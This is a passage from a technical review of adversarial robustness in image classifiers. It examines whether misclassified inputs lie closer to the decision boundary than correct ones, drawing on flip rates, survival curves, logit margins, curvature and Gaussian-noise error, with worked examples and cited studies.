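A radius depends on the single most damaging direction. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) instead made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image and counted how often the label flipped. They allowed only realistic changes, such as different lighting or a small blocked patch. They used 500 images that the network classified correctly, up to 500 that attacks had altered to cause errors, and up to 500 from the network's own training data that it got wrong without any attack.

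The table below gives the average shares of copies that received a new label. The step size sets how strong the changes are, and the last column gives the range over three attacks.

| Data and step size | Correct | Wrong without attack | Wrong because of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.13% | 3.68% | 4.86% to 10.41% |
| MNIST, 5 | 3.00% | 10.32% | 14.82% to 20.60% |
| MNIST, 10 | 6.31% | 14.47% | 19.34% to 27.07% |
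| CIFAR-10, 1 | at most 24.18% | 42.27% | 54.06% to 69.27% |

(The CIFAR-10 figure for correct predictions is the top of a 99% confidence interval.)

Wang and colleagues call the natural errors "comparable" to the ones that attacks caused, which is a bit generous. The natural errors flipped less often in every row, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was about 12 percentage points even for the least sensitive of the three attacks. We should expect a difference because many attacks stop as soon as they cross the boundary, which leaves the altered image right next to it, whereas a natural error can be any distance away. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference with the verifier. On their first network, images from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for very small changes had an average radius of 0.0020, compared with 0.0056 for natural errors.

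How much less robust wrong predictions are than correct ones depends heavily on the strength of the perturbation, even for one network and one dataset. On MNIST, wrong predictions flipped 28 times as often as correct ones at a step size of 1, but only 2.3 times as often at a step size of 10.

Flip rates and radii can also give different pictures of an individual image's robustness. If a random change flips the label, the radius is at most the size of that change. But the radius could still be tiny even when a thousand random changes all leave the label unchanged, because they can easily miss the one damaging direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

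### Survival curves and confidence curves

Radii can also be used to draw a curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as the allowed perturbation grows. It looks a lot like a confidence decay curve, since both have ε on the horizontal axis and start high, then fall as ε increases.

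That curve depends on the true label, so it starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and leaves out the errors. The fix is to count how many inputs keep their predicted label, right or wrong, and to draw one curve for each group:

S(ε) = share of the group with r(x) > ε

Both survival curves then start at 1 (unless an input lies exactly on the boundary). The area under each curve equals the group's average radius, so a fourfold gap in average radius is also a fourfold gap in area. Liu and colleagues plotted their radii this way, with the number of images out of 100 on the vertical axis.

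A single input's survival curve is a step that equals 1 up to the input's radius and 0 after it. A group's curve slopes smoothly only because different inputs fail at different perturbation sizes. A confidence curve can slope even for a single input, because the probability changes both before and after the label does.

The survival curve doesn't show how large a prediction's margin is at the start or how fast it falls. In a made-up example with two classes, one prediction has a margin of 2 that falls by 1 per unit of perturbation, and another has a margin of 8 that falls by 4 per unit. Both change label at ε = 2.

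| Perturbation size | Both labels | Probability, margin 2 | Probability, margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.881 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | unchanged | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 3 | changed | 0.269 | 0.018 |

Their survival curves are identical, but their confidence curves are very different. A difference in radius between correct and wrong predictions therefore does not determine how their confidence falls, although with two classes, the group with smaller radii must reach a probability of 0.5 at smaller perturbations.

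Survival curves can also cross. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ranking of two models can depend on the perturbation size chosen, and the same could happen with two groups of predictions. Comparing the groups at a single size threshold would miss the crossing.

### Decay curves split by correctness

The clearest examples of real decay curves come from particle physics. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, built an attack on the originally predicted class and plotted that class's probability separately for correct and wrong predictions. They wanted to know whether a network's decision would survive changes within the measurement error of a detector, so their attack doesn't use an ordinary norm. It searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

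(1/N) Σ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / (s·σᵢ))² + p²

where N is the number of input values, σᵢ is the assumed uncertainty of value i, and p is the probability of the original class at x′. The first term charges for changes that are large compared with the uncertainty, and the second rewards a lower probability. The attack parameter s scales all the uncertainties, so a larger s makes every change cheaper.

The horizontal axis of their plots is this s, which limits the size of the perturbation but doesn't measure it. Leaving the input unchanged gives a loss of p₀², where p₀ is the original confidence, and this is never more than 1. A change can lower the loss only if the first term stays below p₀², so the root-mean-square change, measured in units of σ, can't exceed s. The attack may stop well short of this limit when a further drop in probability would require too large a change, so the curve can lie above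 the lowest probability that the limit allows.

On MNIST, Flek and colleagues attacked about 200 wrong and 200 correct predictions from a network with over 98% accuracy. The average probability fell much faster for the wrong predictions. About 80% of these changed to the right label, although the attack was designed only to lower the wrong label's probability and had no information about the right one. Correct predictions were also vulnerable. In one pair of examples at s = 0.2, the attack cut the probability of a wrong "8" from almost 99% to 16%, and that of a correct "9" to 6%.

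The second test used the IceCube observatory, which detects neutrinos with light sensors in the Antarctic ice. One of its networks separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. With σ set to 10% of each recorded signal, roughly the experimental uncertainty, simulated electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed label at an s of about 1 or less. Correctly identified tau neutrinos needed much larger values. Flek and colleagues then attacked the seven real events that IceCube had announced as tau neutrinos. Six changed label only when s reached about 10, but one changed below 1. Nobody knows the true labels of these events. The original analysis had expected about 0.5 false detections among them, which is consistent with one fragile event, but seven events are too few to rule out many other explanations.

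The third test, the most informative about confidence, used DeepJet, a network that identifies sprays of particles produced by b-quarks at the Large Hadron Collider. Flek and colleagues picked 200 sprays that the network had labelled "b" with at least 87% confidence, half of them correctly. The average probability still fell faster for the mislabelled half, so high confidence alone doesn't remove the gap.

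But this match is only rough, because the log-odds range from 1.9 at 87% confidence to 6.9 at 99.9%. As with the wide confidence bin in the previous section, the misclassified half may simply have started with lower confidence.

In the two physics tests, some of the gap could also come from the type of event instead of from the mistake. Every prediction in the DeepJet comparison was "b", so all the correct ones were b-quark sprays and all the wrong ones were something else. In the IceCube simulations, one group was all tau neutrinos and the other all electron neutrinos. One type of event might, for example, have more recorded signals for the attack to change. Adding the opposite errors, such as b-quark sprays that the network missed, would help separate the two effects. The MNIST test has less of this problem because both groups can contain any digit.

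In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) plotted a different kind of curve, which shows a network's output along the straight line from an input to the nearest point where two classes tie. They used an optimiser to search for that point. Their 12-layer network was trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each picture instead of the pixels, and it reached 84.05% accuracy. In the few examples they show, the curves for correct and wrong predictions had quite similar shapes, but those for wrong predictions covered a much shorter distance. These examples are too few to establish a pattern.

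### Weak attacks and loose verifiers

An attack can only overestimate a radius. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robustness score may therefore reflect either a robust model or a poor attack. They address this by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input.

Strong attacks seem to find distances close to the true ones where those can be computed exactly. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares a pool of strong attacks with an exact verifier and finds that the attacks overestimated the average distance by about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. An error of that size could not produce a fourfold or fivefold gap.

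Fast estimators are less accurate, but they still allow a fair comparison if their relative error is similar for correct and wrong predictions. If an attack overestimates every radius by 50%, the ratio between the two groups stays the same. If the relative error grows with distance, the ratio is distorted, because correctly classified inputs are farther from the decision boundary.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured errors of this kind. When they extrapolated linearly from the gradient, the estimated distance was too short by a factor of about 2 for pictures very near the boundary, and sometimes 20 or more for pictures farther away. Because the underestimate grows with distance, it would shrink the gap between correct and wrong predictions. Searching along the gradient direction was much more accurate, giving an average distance 1.06 times the true one. However, the gradient pointed further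 away from the direction of the nearest boundary point as the distance grew, which could widen the gap slightly.

RR-Fast extrapolates and RR-BS searches, so they may err in opposite directions, though the sizes of their errors may differ for other networks and norms. RR-Fast uses a step of 0.01, which is more than ten times the median radius of correct predictions on the ResNet18. If the step and the radius use the same pixel scale, RR-Fast measures its slope mostly beyond the decision boundary.

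In practice, errors in the estimated radius seem to matter little for separating correct from wrong predictions. Yan and Weng obtained AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.965 with five different estimators on a WideResNet with altered training, so a crude estimate can evidently preserve most of the ranking even when the distances are wrong.

Verifiers can underestimate the radius, but the figures from Liu and colleagues allow a worst-case check. On their first network, the approximate radii were at least 44% of the exact ones. If the approximation was perfect for the correct predictions and as loose as possible for the wrong ones, the exact average for the wrong predictions would be 0.0056/0.44, or about 0.0127. The average for the correct predictions, 0.0227, would still be about 1.8 times as large. The ratio on that network is therefore at least 1.8, provided that the exact radii were not larger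 where the verifier recorded zero.

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't pass the same check. Its ratio was about 1.9, and the verifier's looseness, which could be as much as a factor of 1/0.44, or 2.3, could produce that ratio even if the two groups had equal radii. There is no particular reason to think the verifier was that much looser on one group than the other, but Liu and colleagues couldn't rule it out. They had no exact radii for their convolutional networks because the exact method had not finished after several days. They also tried CLEVER, a tool that estimates the radius without proving anything, on two of their MNIST networks. The gap was smaller, and on the network where they could check, CLEVER's estimates were much farther from the exact radii than the verifier's approximations were.

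### How much the groups overlap

The robustness of correct and wrong predictions overlaps more than the averages suggest. On Yan and Weng's ResNet18, the median radius was more than five times as large for correct predictions, but the AUROC was 0.829, so in a random pair of one correct and one wrong prediction, the wrong one had the larger radius about one time in six.

The overlap also appears on the MNIST network, where the lowest threshold in the table that caught every error rejected 24% of the correct predictions too. These correct but fragile predictions are easy to overlook because the usual comparison draws attention to the errors.

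Some wrong predictions are also very stable. Kalita and Singh found that these "stable but wrong" predictions were common in models for a retinal imaging task, and remained so when they retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch on retinal images. The changes they used were mild, however, and a perturbation designed to change the predicted label might still have overturned many of those errors quickly.

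## Distance to the decision boundary as an explanation

The usual explanation for the gap is that wrong predictions lie closer to the decision boundary. On its own this is only a restatement, because the robust radius is, by definition, the distance to the boundary. The explanation has content only if it gives a reason for the short distance that one can check without running an attack. The full argument goes like this:

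1. Errors concentrate on inputs whose classes the model finds hard to separate.
2. The logit margin of those inputs is small.
3. At ordinary steepness, a small margin means a short distance to the boundary.
4. So wrong predictions change label under smaller perturbations than correct ones.

Yan and Weng use the radius as a confidence score, based on the similar intuition that predictions should be trusted less for inputs near the boundary. The argument works fairly well for averages, but every step has exceptions.

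### Where errors fall

A task has a true boundary, where the correct label changes, and a model has its own boundary, where its prediction changes. With two classes, the model misclassifies the inputs that fall between the two boundaries. If the model has learned the task well, the space between them is thin, so any misclassified input is close to both.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, checked this on an artificial visual task whose true boundary they knew. With nearly unlimited training data, test errors tended to lie near the true boundary, on pictures that people would also find harder. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only perturbed pictures that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were again near the true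 boundary.

This supports the first step but complicates the rest. If adversarial examples exist almost everywhere, the model's boundary also runs close to easy, correctly classified pictures, so the explanation requires misclassified pictures to be even closer. The result also depends on plentiful data. A model with little data may put its boundary far from the true one, leaving room between them for misclassified pictures that are far from both.

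Fawzi and colleagues prove that if the mean images of two classes are close together, every linear classifier with a low error rate has low average robustness, whatever the training method. The theorem links hard-to-separate classes to short distances from the decision boundary, but it describes a task as a whole and doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones.

Mickisch and colleagues suggest another reason for the short distances, which doesn't depend on the classes being hard to separate. The training loss penalises mistakes, so each round of training pushes the boundary towards the images that the network currently misclassifies. Most images misclassified after one round had also been misclassified after the previous round, and the average distance of misclassified images from the boundary kept shrinking. In networks trained partly on adversarially perturbed images, this distance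 also shrank, while the average for all images stayed fairly stable. Training pushes the boundary directly towards training images only, but misclassified test images showed the same trend, presumably because they resemble training images that were also hard to classify.

### A confidence gap from calibration alone

The second step follows without a theory of hard images, because a calibrated model whose confidence varies must have lower confidence, on average, in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones.

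Suppose a calibrated model makes 900 predictions at a confidence of 0.99 and 100 at 0.60.

| Confidence | Predictions | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Only a tenth of the predictions have low confidence, but they produce 40 of the 49 expected errors. The errors therefore have an average confidence of 0.67, compared with 0.97 for the correct predictions. For any calibrated model, a little algebra gives the size of this gap:

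average confidence when correct − average confidence when wrong = variance of confidence / (μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the average confidence over all predictions. In the example, this is 0.0137/0.0466, or 0.29. The gap disappears only when confidence never varies, as in the first section's model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit margin of 4.60, and 0.60 to a margin of 0.41. The average margin is then 4.33 for the correct predictions and 1.17 for the wrong ones. If a perturbation lowered every margin at the same rate, the average radius would be 3.7 times as large for the correct predictions as for the wrong ones, close to the fourfold gap that Liu and colleagues measured on their first MNIST network. The match is a coincidence because the numbers here are made up, but the example shows that a gap of this size doesn't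 require the errors to be unusually sensitive.

Real networks may not behave as in the example, because many of them are overconfident. Suppose the model is right on only 90% of the predictions it makes with 0.99 confidence. It then makes 90 errors at 0.99 and 40 at 0.60, so the errors have an average confidence of 0.87 and an average margin of 3.31. The averages for correct predictions barely change, at 0.96 and 4.31. The expected ratio between the radii drops from 3.7 to 1.3, so a fourfold gap in an overconfident network like this would need further explanation.

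Mickisch and colleagues found that their networks usually gave high confidence to both correct and wrong predictions, even though the wrong ones were much closer to the boundary. But predictions with similarly high confidence can have very different logit margins. With two classes, confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to margins of 4.60 and 9.21.

Calibration also doesn't explain why a confident error would change label early. In the original example, the nine errors and the 891 correct predictions at 0.99 confidence all start with the same margin.

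### From logit margin to distance

The third step turns a difference between scores into a distance between pictures. Let m(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival class. For a small perturbation δ, the margin changes almost linearly:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

An attacker with a limit of ε wants the last term to be as negative as possible. Under the L-infinity norm, the best choice is a step like that of the fast gradient sign method, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under the L2 norm, the best choice moves the picture straight against the gradient and lowers the margin by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Mathematicians call the quantity that multiplies ε the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇m(x)‖* below. Setting the margin to zero gives the first-order distance:

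r(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖*

This is the earlier ratio of margin to local steepness, and the rival class with the smallest ratio again sets the estimate.

The formula is exact for a two-class linear classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this for all Lp norms, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. For a deep network, the formula is an approximation. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the L2 version by replacing the curved decision boundary with a flat surface tangent to it.

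For example, a linear classifier with two features might have the margin m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. The gradient of this margin is (3, 4) everywhere. Its Euclidean length is 5, and the absolute values of its components sum to 7.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Margin | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Moving the first input 0.40 units against the gradient subtracts 0.24 from x₁ and 0.32 from x₂. The new input is (0.56, 0.08), and its margin is 1.68 + 0.32 − 2 = 0, which confirms the first L2 distance. The second input has a quarter of the first input's margin and is a quarter as far from the boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, steepness is the same everywhere, so the input with the smaller margin is always closer to the boundary.

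Steepness varies in a deep network, so the third step can fail even if the network is smooth. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out that a cap on steepness doesn't guarantee that margins and distances rank inputs in the same order. If the steepness never exceeds L, the radius is at least m/L, so a large margin guarantees a long distance. But an input with a small margin may also be far from the boundary, if it sits in a region where the margin hardly changes. For example, an input with a margin of 0.5 and a constant steepness of 0.5 is 1.0 from the boundary, farther than either input in the table.

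### When curvature breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that the margin keeps falling at its initial rate. If the rate itself changes steadily, the margin after moving a distance t against the gradient is

m(t) = m₀ − gt + ct²/2

where g is the starting steepness and c measures the curvature. If c is positive, the fall slows down and the boundary is farther than the estimate. If c is negative, the fall speeds up and the boundary is closer.

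In *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, Yueksel (2026) analyses the same calculation to find how much a person must change their details to reverse an automated rejection. When the distance is short relative to the curvature, the error of the estimate is about c/(2g) times the squared distance. With g = 5 and c = 2, an input with a margin of 2.0 has an estimated distance of 0.400 and a true distance of 0.438, an error of almost 10%. For a margin of 0.5, the estimate is 0.100 and the true distance is 0.102, an error of 2%. If c were above 6.25, the first input would never reach the boundary along this line, because its margin would stop falling before it reached zero.

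The estimate is therefore most reliable close to the boundary, where the explanation places most misclassified inputs. The estimate's errors in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's measurements follow the same trend, though they were large even at short distances. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested the estimate on networks made of piecewise linear units and found that it was typically accurate and improved as the networks grew to over six million parameters. However, the inputs had only ten features, and all 200 of them lay between two decision boundaries, so the test provides little evidence about pictures far from any boundary.

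The shape of the boundary also matters, because the nearest point may not lie in the direction of the gradient. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this shape around CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Training on adversarial images made the boundaries flatter, so the first-order distance may be more accurate for networks trained this way. The study used only correctly classified images, so it doesn't show whether boundaries curve differently near misclassified ones.

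The choice of score also changes the estimate. Yueksel shows that rescaling a score can make the first-order distance any positive value without moving the boundary. For the linear input with a margin of 2.0, the logits give the exact L2 distance of 0.40. Applying the same formula to the probability of the predicted class, measured from the tie at 0.5, gives 0.73 because softmax flattens the slope at high confidence.

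### Margin and distance in real networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the third step directly on 32 networks that had trained on attacked CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 pictures. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they ran an attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. They then ranked the pictures by distance to that point and by logit margin, and compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs of pictures that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

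The correlation between margin and distance to the decision boundary was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. Ignoring ties, this means that the picture with the larger margin was also farther from the boundary in 84% to 93% of pairs. The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, but they were no less accurate under attack than many networks with high correlations. So a small margin usually means a short distance in networks of this kind, but a network can be fairly robust even if the correlation is weak.

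These results combine correct and wrong predictions. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that a fragility score can't show whether a prediction is wrong, because a fragile input may lie on either side of the boundary. They left out ordinary networks, where a small attack can change the prediction for almost every image and differences in distance may mean little.

Kalita and Singh prove a weaker statement that holds for every input and every kind of change. If a change flips the label, the original margin was at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. This is because a flip has to erase the whole margin between the predicted class and its rival, and a change in the logits reduces that margin by at most √2 times its length. The reduction is largest when the change lowers the predicted class's logit and raises the rival's by the same amount. In the cat picture from the first section,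 the logits went from 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0 to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.0. The length of that change is 1.56, and √2 times this is 2.2, which is more than the original margin of 2.0. The inequality applies to changes in the logits, not in the pixels, so by itself it doesn't give the picture's distance to the decision boundary.

Text models show a similar pattern. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, a 2026 benchmark, tested six language models on altered French text. In every model, the flip rate was highest for the quarter of predictions with the smallest margin, the gap between the top two probabilities. The benchmark counts only flips from correct to incorrect, so it supports the link between margin and stability but doesn't compare the stability of correct and wrong answers.

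### Test error in Gaussian noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connect the distance to the nearest error with a quantity that is easier to measure, the network's error rate on images with added Gaussian noise. This noise changes each pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat, so that the errors fill the half of the space beyond it. Whether a noisy copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves the picture in the one direction that points straight at it. That movement is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross, the L2 distance from the clean picture to the boundary must be

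d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the curve below it. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23.

This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A 1% error rate under this noise implies an error only 0.23 away, less than one-twentieth of the noise's length.

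Ford and colleagues then checked whether real networks follow the formula. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction. But each point in their plots is the median of 50 pictures, so the fit is much better evidence about typical pictures than about any particular one.

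An ImageNet picture of a panda shows the difference. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, reasonably close to the 0.189 found with an attack aimed at that label. But an attack free to choose any label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The panda's robust radius is therefore at most a tenth of the distance estimated from the poodle errors.

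Their second result doesn't assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction μ (below one half) of a picture's noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier. The five models they measured were already close to this limit. The theorem limits only the median over many noisy copies, not the distance from the clean picture or from one particular copy. Results for clean and noisy pictures can therefore differ. For example, a network trained on attacked MNIST digits became more robust to small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise.

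Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give further reason not to assume a flat boundary for single inputs. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then gave each successfully attacked image 2,000 random perturbations. Perturbations of up to twice the size of the successful attack flipped only 0.17% of these images, which confirms that random changes rarely reach a nearby boundary. Perturbations of up to ten times the size flipped 41%, whereas fewer than one image in 30,000 would have flipped if the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found. For many of these images, either the boundary bends towards them in other directions or the attack missed a closer point.

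Neither of Ford and colleagues' results measures how robust wrong predictions are, because they define distance as how far a picture is from the nearest error, which is zero if the picture is already misclassified. The half-space formula still works for wrong predictions if μ is defined by changes in the predicted label instead of errors, since its derivation never uses the true label.

With that substitution, the formula also explains how two groups can have very different flip rates but only modestly different radii. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 flips one input 0.1% of the time and another 3% of the time. Their distances to the boundary are 0.31 and 0.19, so a thirtyfold difference in flip rate corresponds to a 1.6-fold difference in distance. The flip rates that Wang and colleagues measured came from other kinds of change and are averages over many pictures, so one can't convert them into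 distances this way, but the same effect probably contributed to their 28-fold ratio.

### Logit differences and the growth of adversarial error

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, use the logits to study the same distance. They define adversarial error as the accuracy that a network loses under an attack of size ε. For small ε, this error grew as a power of ε in every network they tried. The exponent was between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, so doubling a small perturbation roughly doubled the lost accuracy. The power law held for linear models, large ImageNet networks, and even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled digit labels.

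Their explanation starts with a single input. They predict the perturbation size that changes its label from the predicted class's lead over a rival, Δ, and the rate at which the attack closes that lead, s:

ε̂ = Δ / s

This is the same first-order distance, but with the rate taken along the direction the attack follows. Cubuk and colleagues compared the predicted value with the measured one for every MNIST test digit. The two agreed well where the measured value was small and less well where it was large, as expected if curvature causes the error.

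To explain the power law, they simplified further by replacing each input's rate with the dataset average. They also kept only the runner-up class, which was the first to overtake the predicted class in more than 95% of successful fast gradient sign attacks over a wide range of sizes. Under these simplifications, the share of labels that change at size ε is the share of inputs whose logit margin is below ε times the average rate.

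The power law depends on how many inputs have small margins. Cubuk and colleagues show that if the logits were independent random numbers, the density of margins would be roughly constant near zero. Then if 2% of inputs had margins below 0.1, about 4% would have margins below 0.2, and doubling the perturbation would flip about twice as many labels. Real logits are not independent, but their margins had nearly the same distribution near zero. An attack that aims for the least likely class has to close the gap between the largest and smallest logits, which is less often near zero, and the error under this attack grew with a larger exponent, between 1.8 and 2.5.

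The power law describes how many inputs flip, not which ones. The calculation with each input's own rate applies to single inputs, and the MNIST comparison supports it at short distances. The version with an average rate also correlated strongly with the measured sizes on MNIST, which suggests that margins account for much of the variation between inputs there.

Cubuk and colleagues assume that the network classifies every clean input correctly, so they don't compare correct and wrong predictions either. But the ratio Δ/s doesn't depend on the true label, so it also applies to wrong predictions if the attack tries to change the predicted class. Combined with the calibration example, the ratio implies that errors are over-represented among the first labels to flip, because they are over-represented among small margins. Using an average rate for s assumes that the margin shrinks equally fast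 for correct and wrong predictions. If it shrank faster for wrong ones, the ratio would underestimate the gap in robustness.

### Confident errors far from the boundary

The main objection to the argument is that some wrong predictions are confident and far from any boundary. The linear classifier above gives the input (2, 1.5) a margin of 10, which is a confidence of 0.99995 with two classes, and the input is at an L2 distance of 2.0 from the boundary. If this input belongs to the other class, the prediction is wrong but five times as robust as a correct prediction at (0.8, 0.4). This could happen because the model never learned a feature that matters, because its training data lacked inputs of this kind, or because the input's test label is wrong.

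The argument doesn't explain these errors, because its second step is false for them. Kalita and Singh infer a similar limit from their inequality, expecting stability to give the same information as confidence except where the original output is misleading.

Misclassified inputs can have a smaller average radius than correctly classified ones even when many of the errors are confident. In the calibrated example, 40 of the 49 errors (82%) have small margins, and these alone bring the group's average radius far below that of the correct predictions. In the overconfident version, only 40 of 130 errors (31%) have small margins. The gap remains but is much smaller, and the other 90 errors are as far from the boundary as a typical correct prediction. The argument therefore explains less when a larger share of a network's errors are confident.

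One could measure its share of the gap directly. The first-order distance is margin divided by steepness, so if one averages with geometric means (which average the logarithms), the ratio between the radii of the two groups splits exactly into two factors:

ratio of radii = ratio of margins × inverse ratio of steepness

If correct predictions have four times the radius and twice the margin of wrong ones, the wrong predictions must also be twice as steep. The boundary-distance argument then explains only half of the gap in radius on a logarithmic scale. It would explain the whole gap if the margins differed fourfold.

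None of these experiments reports both factors separately for correct and wrong predictions. The high correlations that Ngnawé and colleagues found suggest that margins account for most of the gap in networks trained on adversarially perturbed images. There is less evidence for ordinary networks, and the gap that Flek and colleagues found among confident DeepJet predictions could come from either factor.

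## Local steepness and fragile features as explanations

Under the distance argument, a short robust radius comes from a small logit margin, so a correct and a wrong prediction that start with the same margin should be equally robust. If the wrong prediction still changes label at a smaller perturbation, its margin must fall faster as the perturbation grows.

With two classes, predictions of equal confidence have equal margins, so matching on confidence is enough to isolate steepness. But saying that confidence is "steeper" around misclassified inputs only restates the robustness gap. The explanation still has to come from some property of the images or the network.

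### Errors among equally confident predictions

The most direct evidence that the gap remains after matching comes from Bennette and colleagues, who measured how much each picture must be altered before its label changes, adjusting for confidence. They used the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered picture that already has the other label, then moves it back towards the original in random steps while keeping that label. They averaged the remaining change over all pixel values to get its size. They then fitted a smooth curve to these sizes as a function of confidence, and subtracted the curve's value at each picture's confidence from the size of its change. The result, which they call the adversarial distance, is negative for a picture whose label changes after an unusually small alteration for its confidence.

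They then used this measure to search for errors in three two-class tasks, each with a built-in cause of confident mistakes. The training set for the cat and dog network had no black cats. The network that sorted faces by gender was trained on colour pictures but tested on greyscale ones. The network that separated shoes from other footwear was trained for too long. All three used temperature scaling to reduce ordinary overconfidence.

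Bennette and colleagues ran 1,000 searches per task. For each search, they took 2,000 random test pictures that the network had put in one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and checked the true labels of the 50 with the lowest adversarial distance. They then compared the number of errors with the number expected from the network's confidences.

On cats and dogs, the first 20 pictures chosen by adversarial distance contained four times as many errors as expected. Random choice among pictures of similar confidence yielded almost exactly the expected number. Adversarial distance also gave the highest ratio of actual to expected errors in the other two tasks, but those networks were more overconfident on the test pictures, so the cat and dog result is the clearest.

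This is good evidence that errors are over-represented among predictions that change unusually early for their confidence, but it mostly concerns the extreme end of the ranking. Twenty pictures are 1% of the 2,000, and after 50 pictures the ratio had dropped to somewhat above two. Even if the ratio for all 50 was 2.5, it was only about 1.5 for the last 30. Bennette and colleagues also built the tasks to produce confident errors, so an ordinary test set might show a smaller effect. Kalita and Singh found almost no difference at a fixed margin under mild changes such as blur (an AUROC of 0.515), but such changes rarely follow the steepest direction.

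### Gradients before and after softmax

One can also measure steepness without an attack, from the gradients at the unperturbed picture. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) does this with the input-output Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that class's probability changes with that pixel value. The paper uses the table's norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm measures average sensitivity rather than sensitivity to an attack, since for weak random noise, the expected squared change in the probabilities is the noise variance times the squared norm.

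Novak and colleagues studied five networks for each of four image datasets, and every network fitted its training images perfectly or almost perfectly. They plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss for the true label on 1,000 test images per dataset. The highest norms belonged mostly to misclassified images, which appears to support the idea that networks are steeper at the inputs they misclassify, although some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

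Both findings follow largely from softmax. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss l is −ln p, so p = e⁻ˡ. Novak and colleagues show that the part of the Jacobian belonging to the true class is roughly proportional to

e⁻ˡ(1 − e⁻ˡ) = p(1 − p)

This is the same factor that makes a decay curve S-shaped.

| Probability of the true class | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
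| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The probabilities respond most when the true class has a probability of about 0.5, where errors are common. They hardly respond near 0 or 1, where softmax is saturated. When a network makes a very confident error, giving the true class a probability of one in a million, the factor is a hundred times smaller than for a correct prediction at 0.9999.

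So high norms among the errors don't show that their logits are steep. The derivation assumes that the logit gradients have about the same length for every class and every image, and its formula closely matched the measured true-class values for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This match is weak evidence against a large difference in logit steepness between errors and correct predictions. But the values span many orders of magnitude, so it would be easy to miss on the plot if the logits were twice as steep for errors.

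The gradient of the probability and the gradient of the logit margin can even rank two predictions in opposite orders. Here are two made-up predictions with two classes and constant steepness:

| Prediction | Margin | Margin lost per unit | Initial probability lost per unit | Label changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
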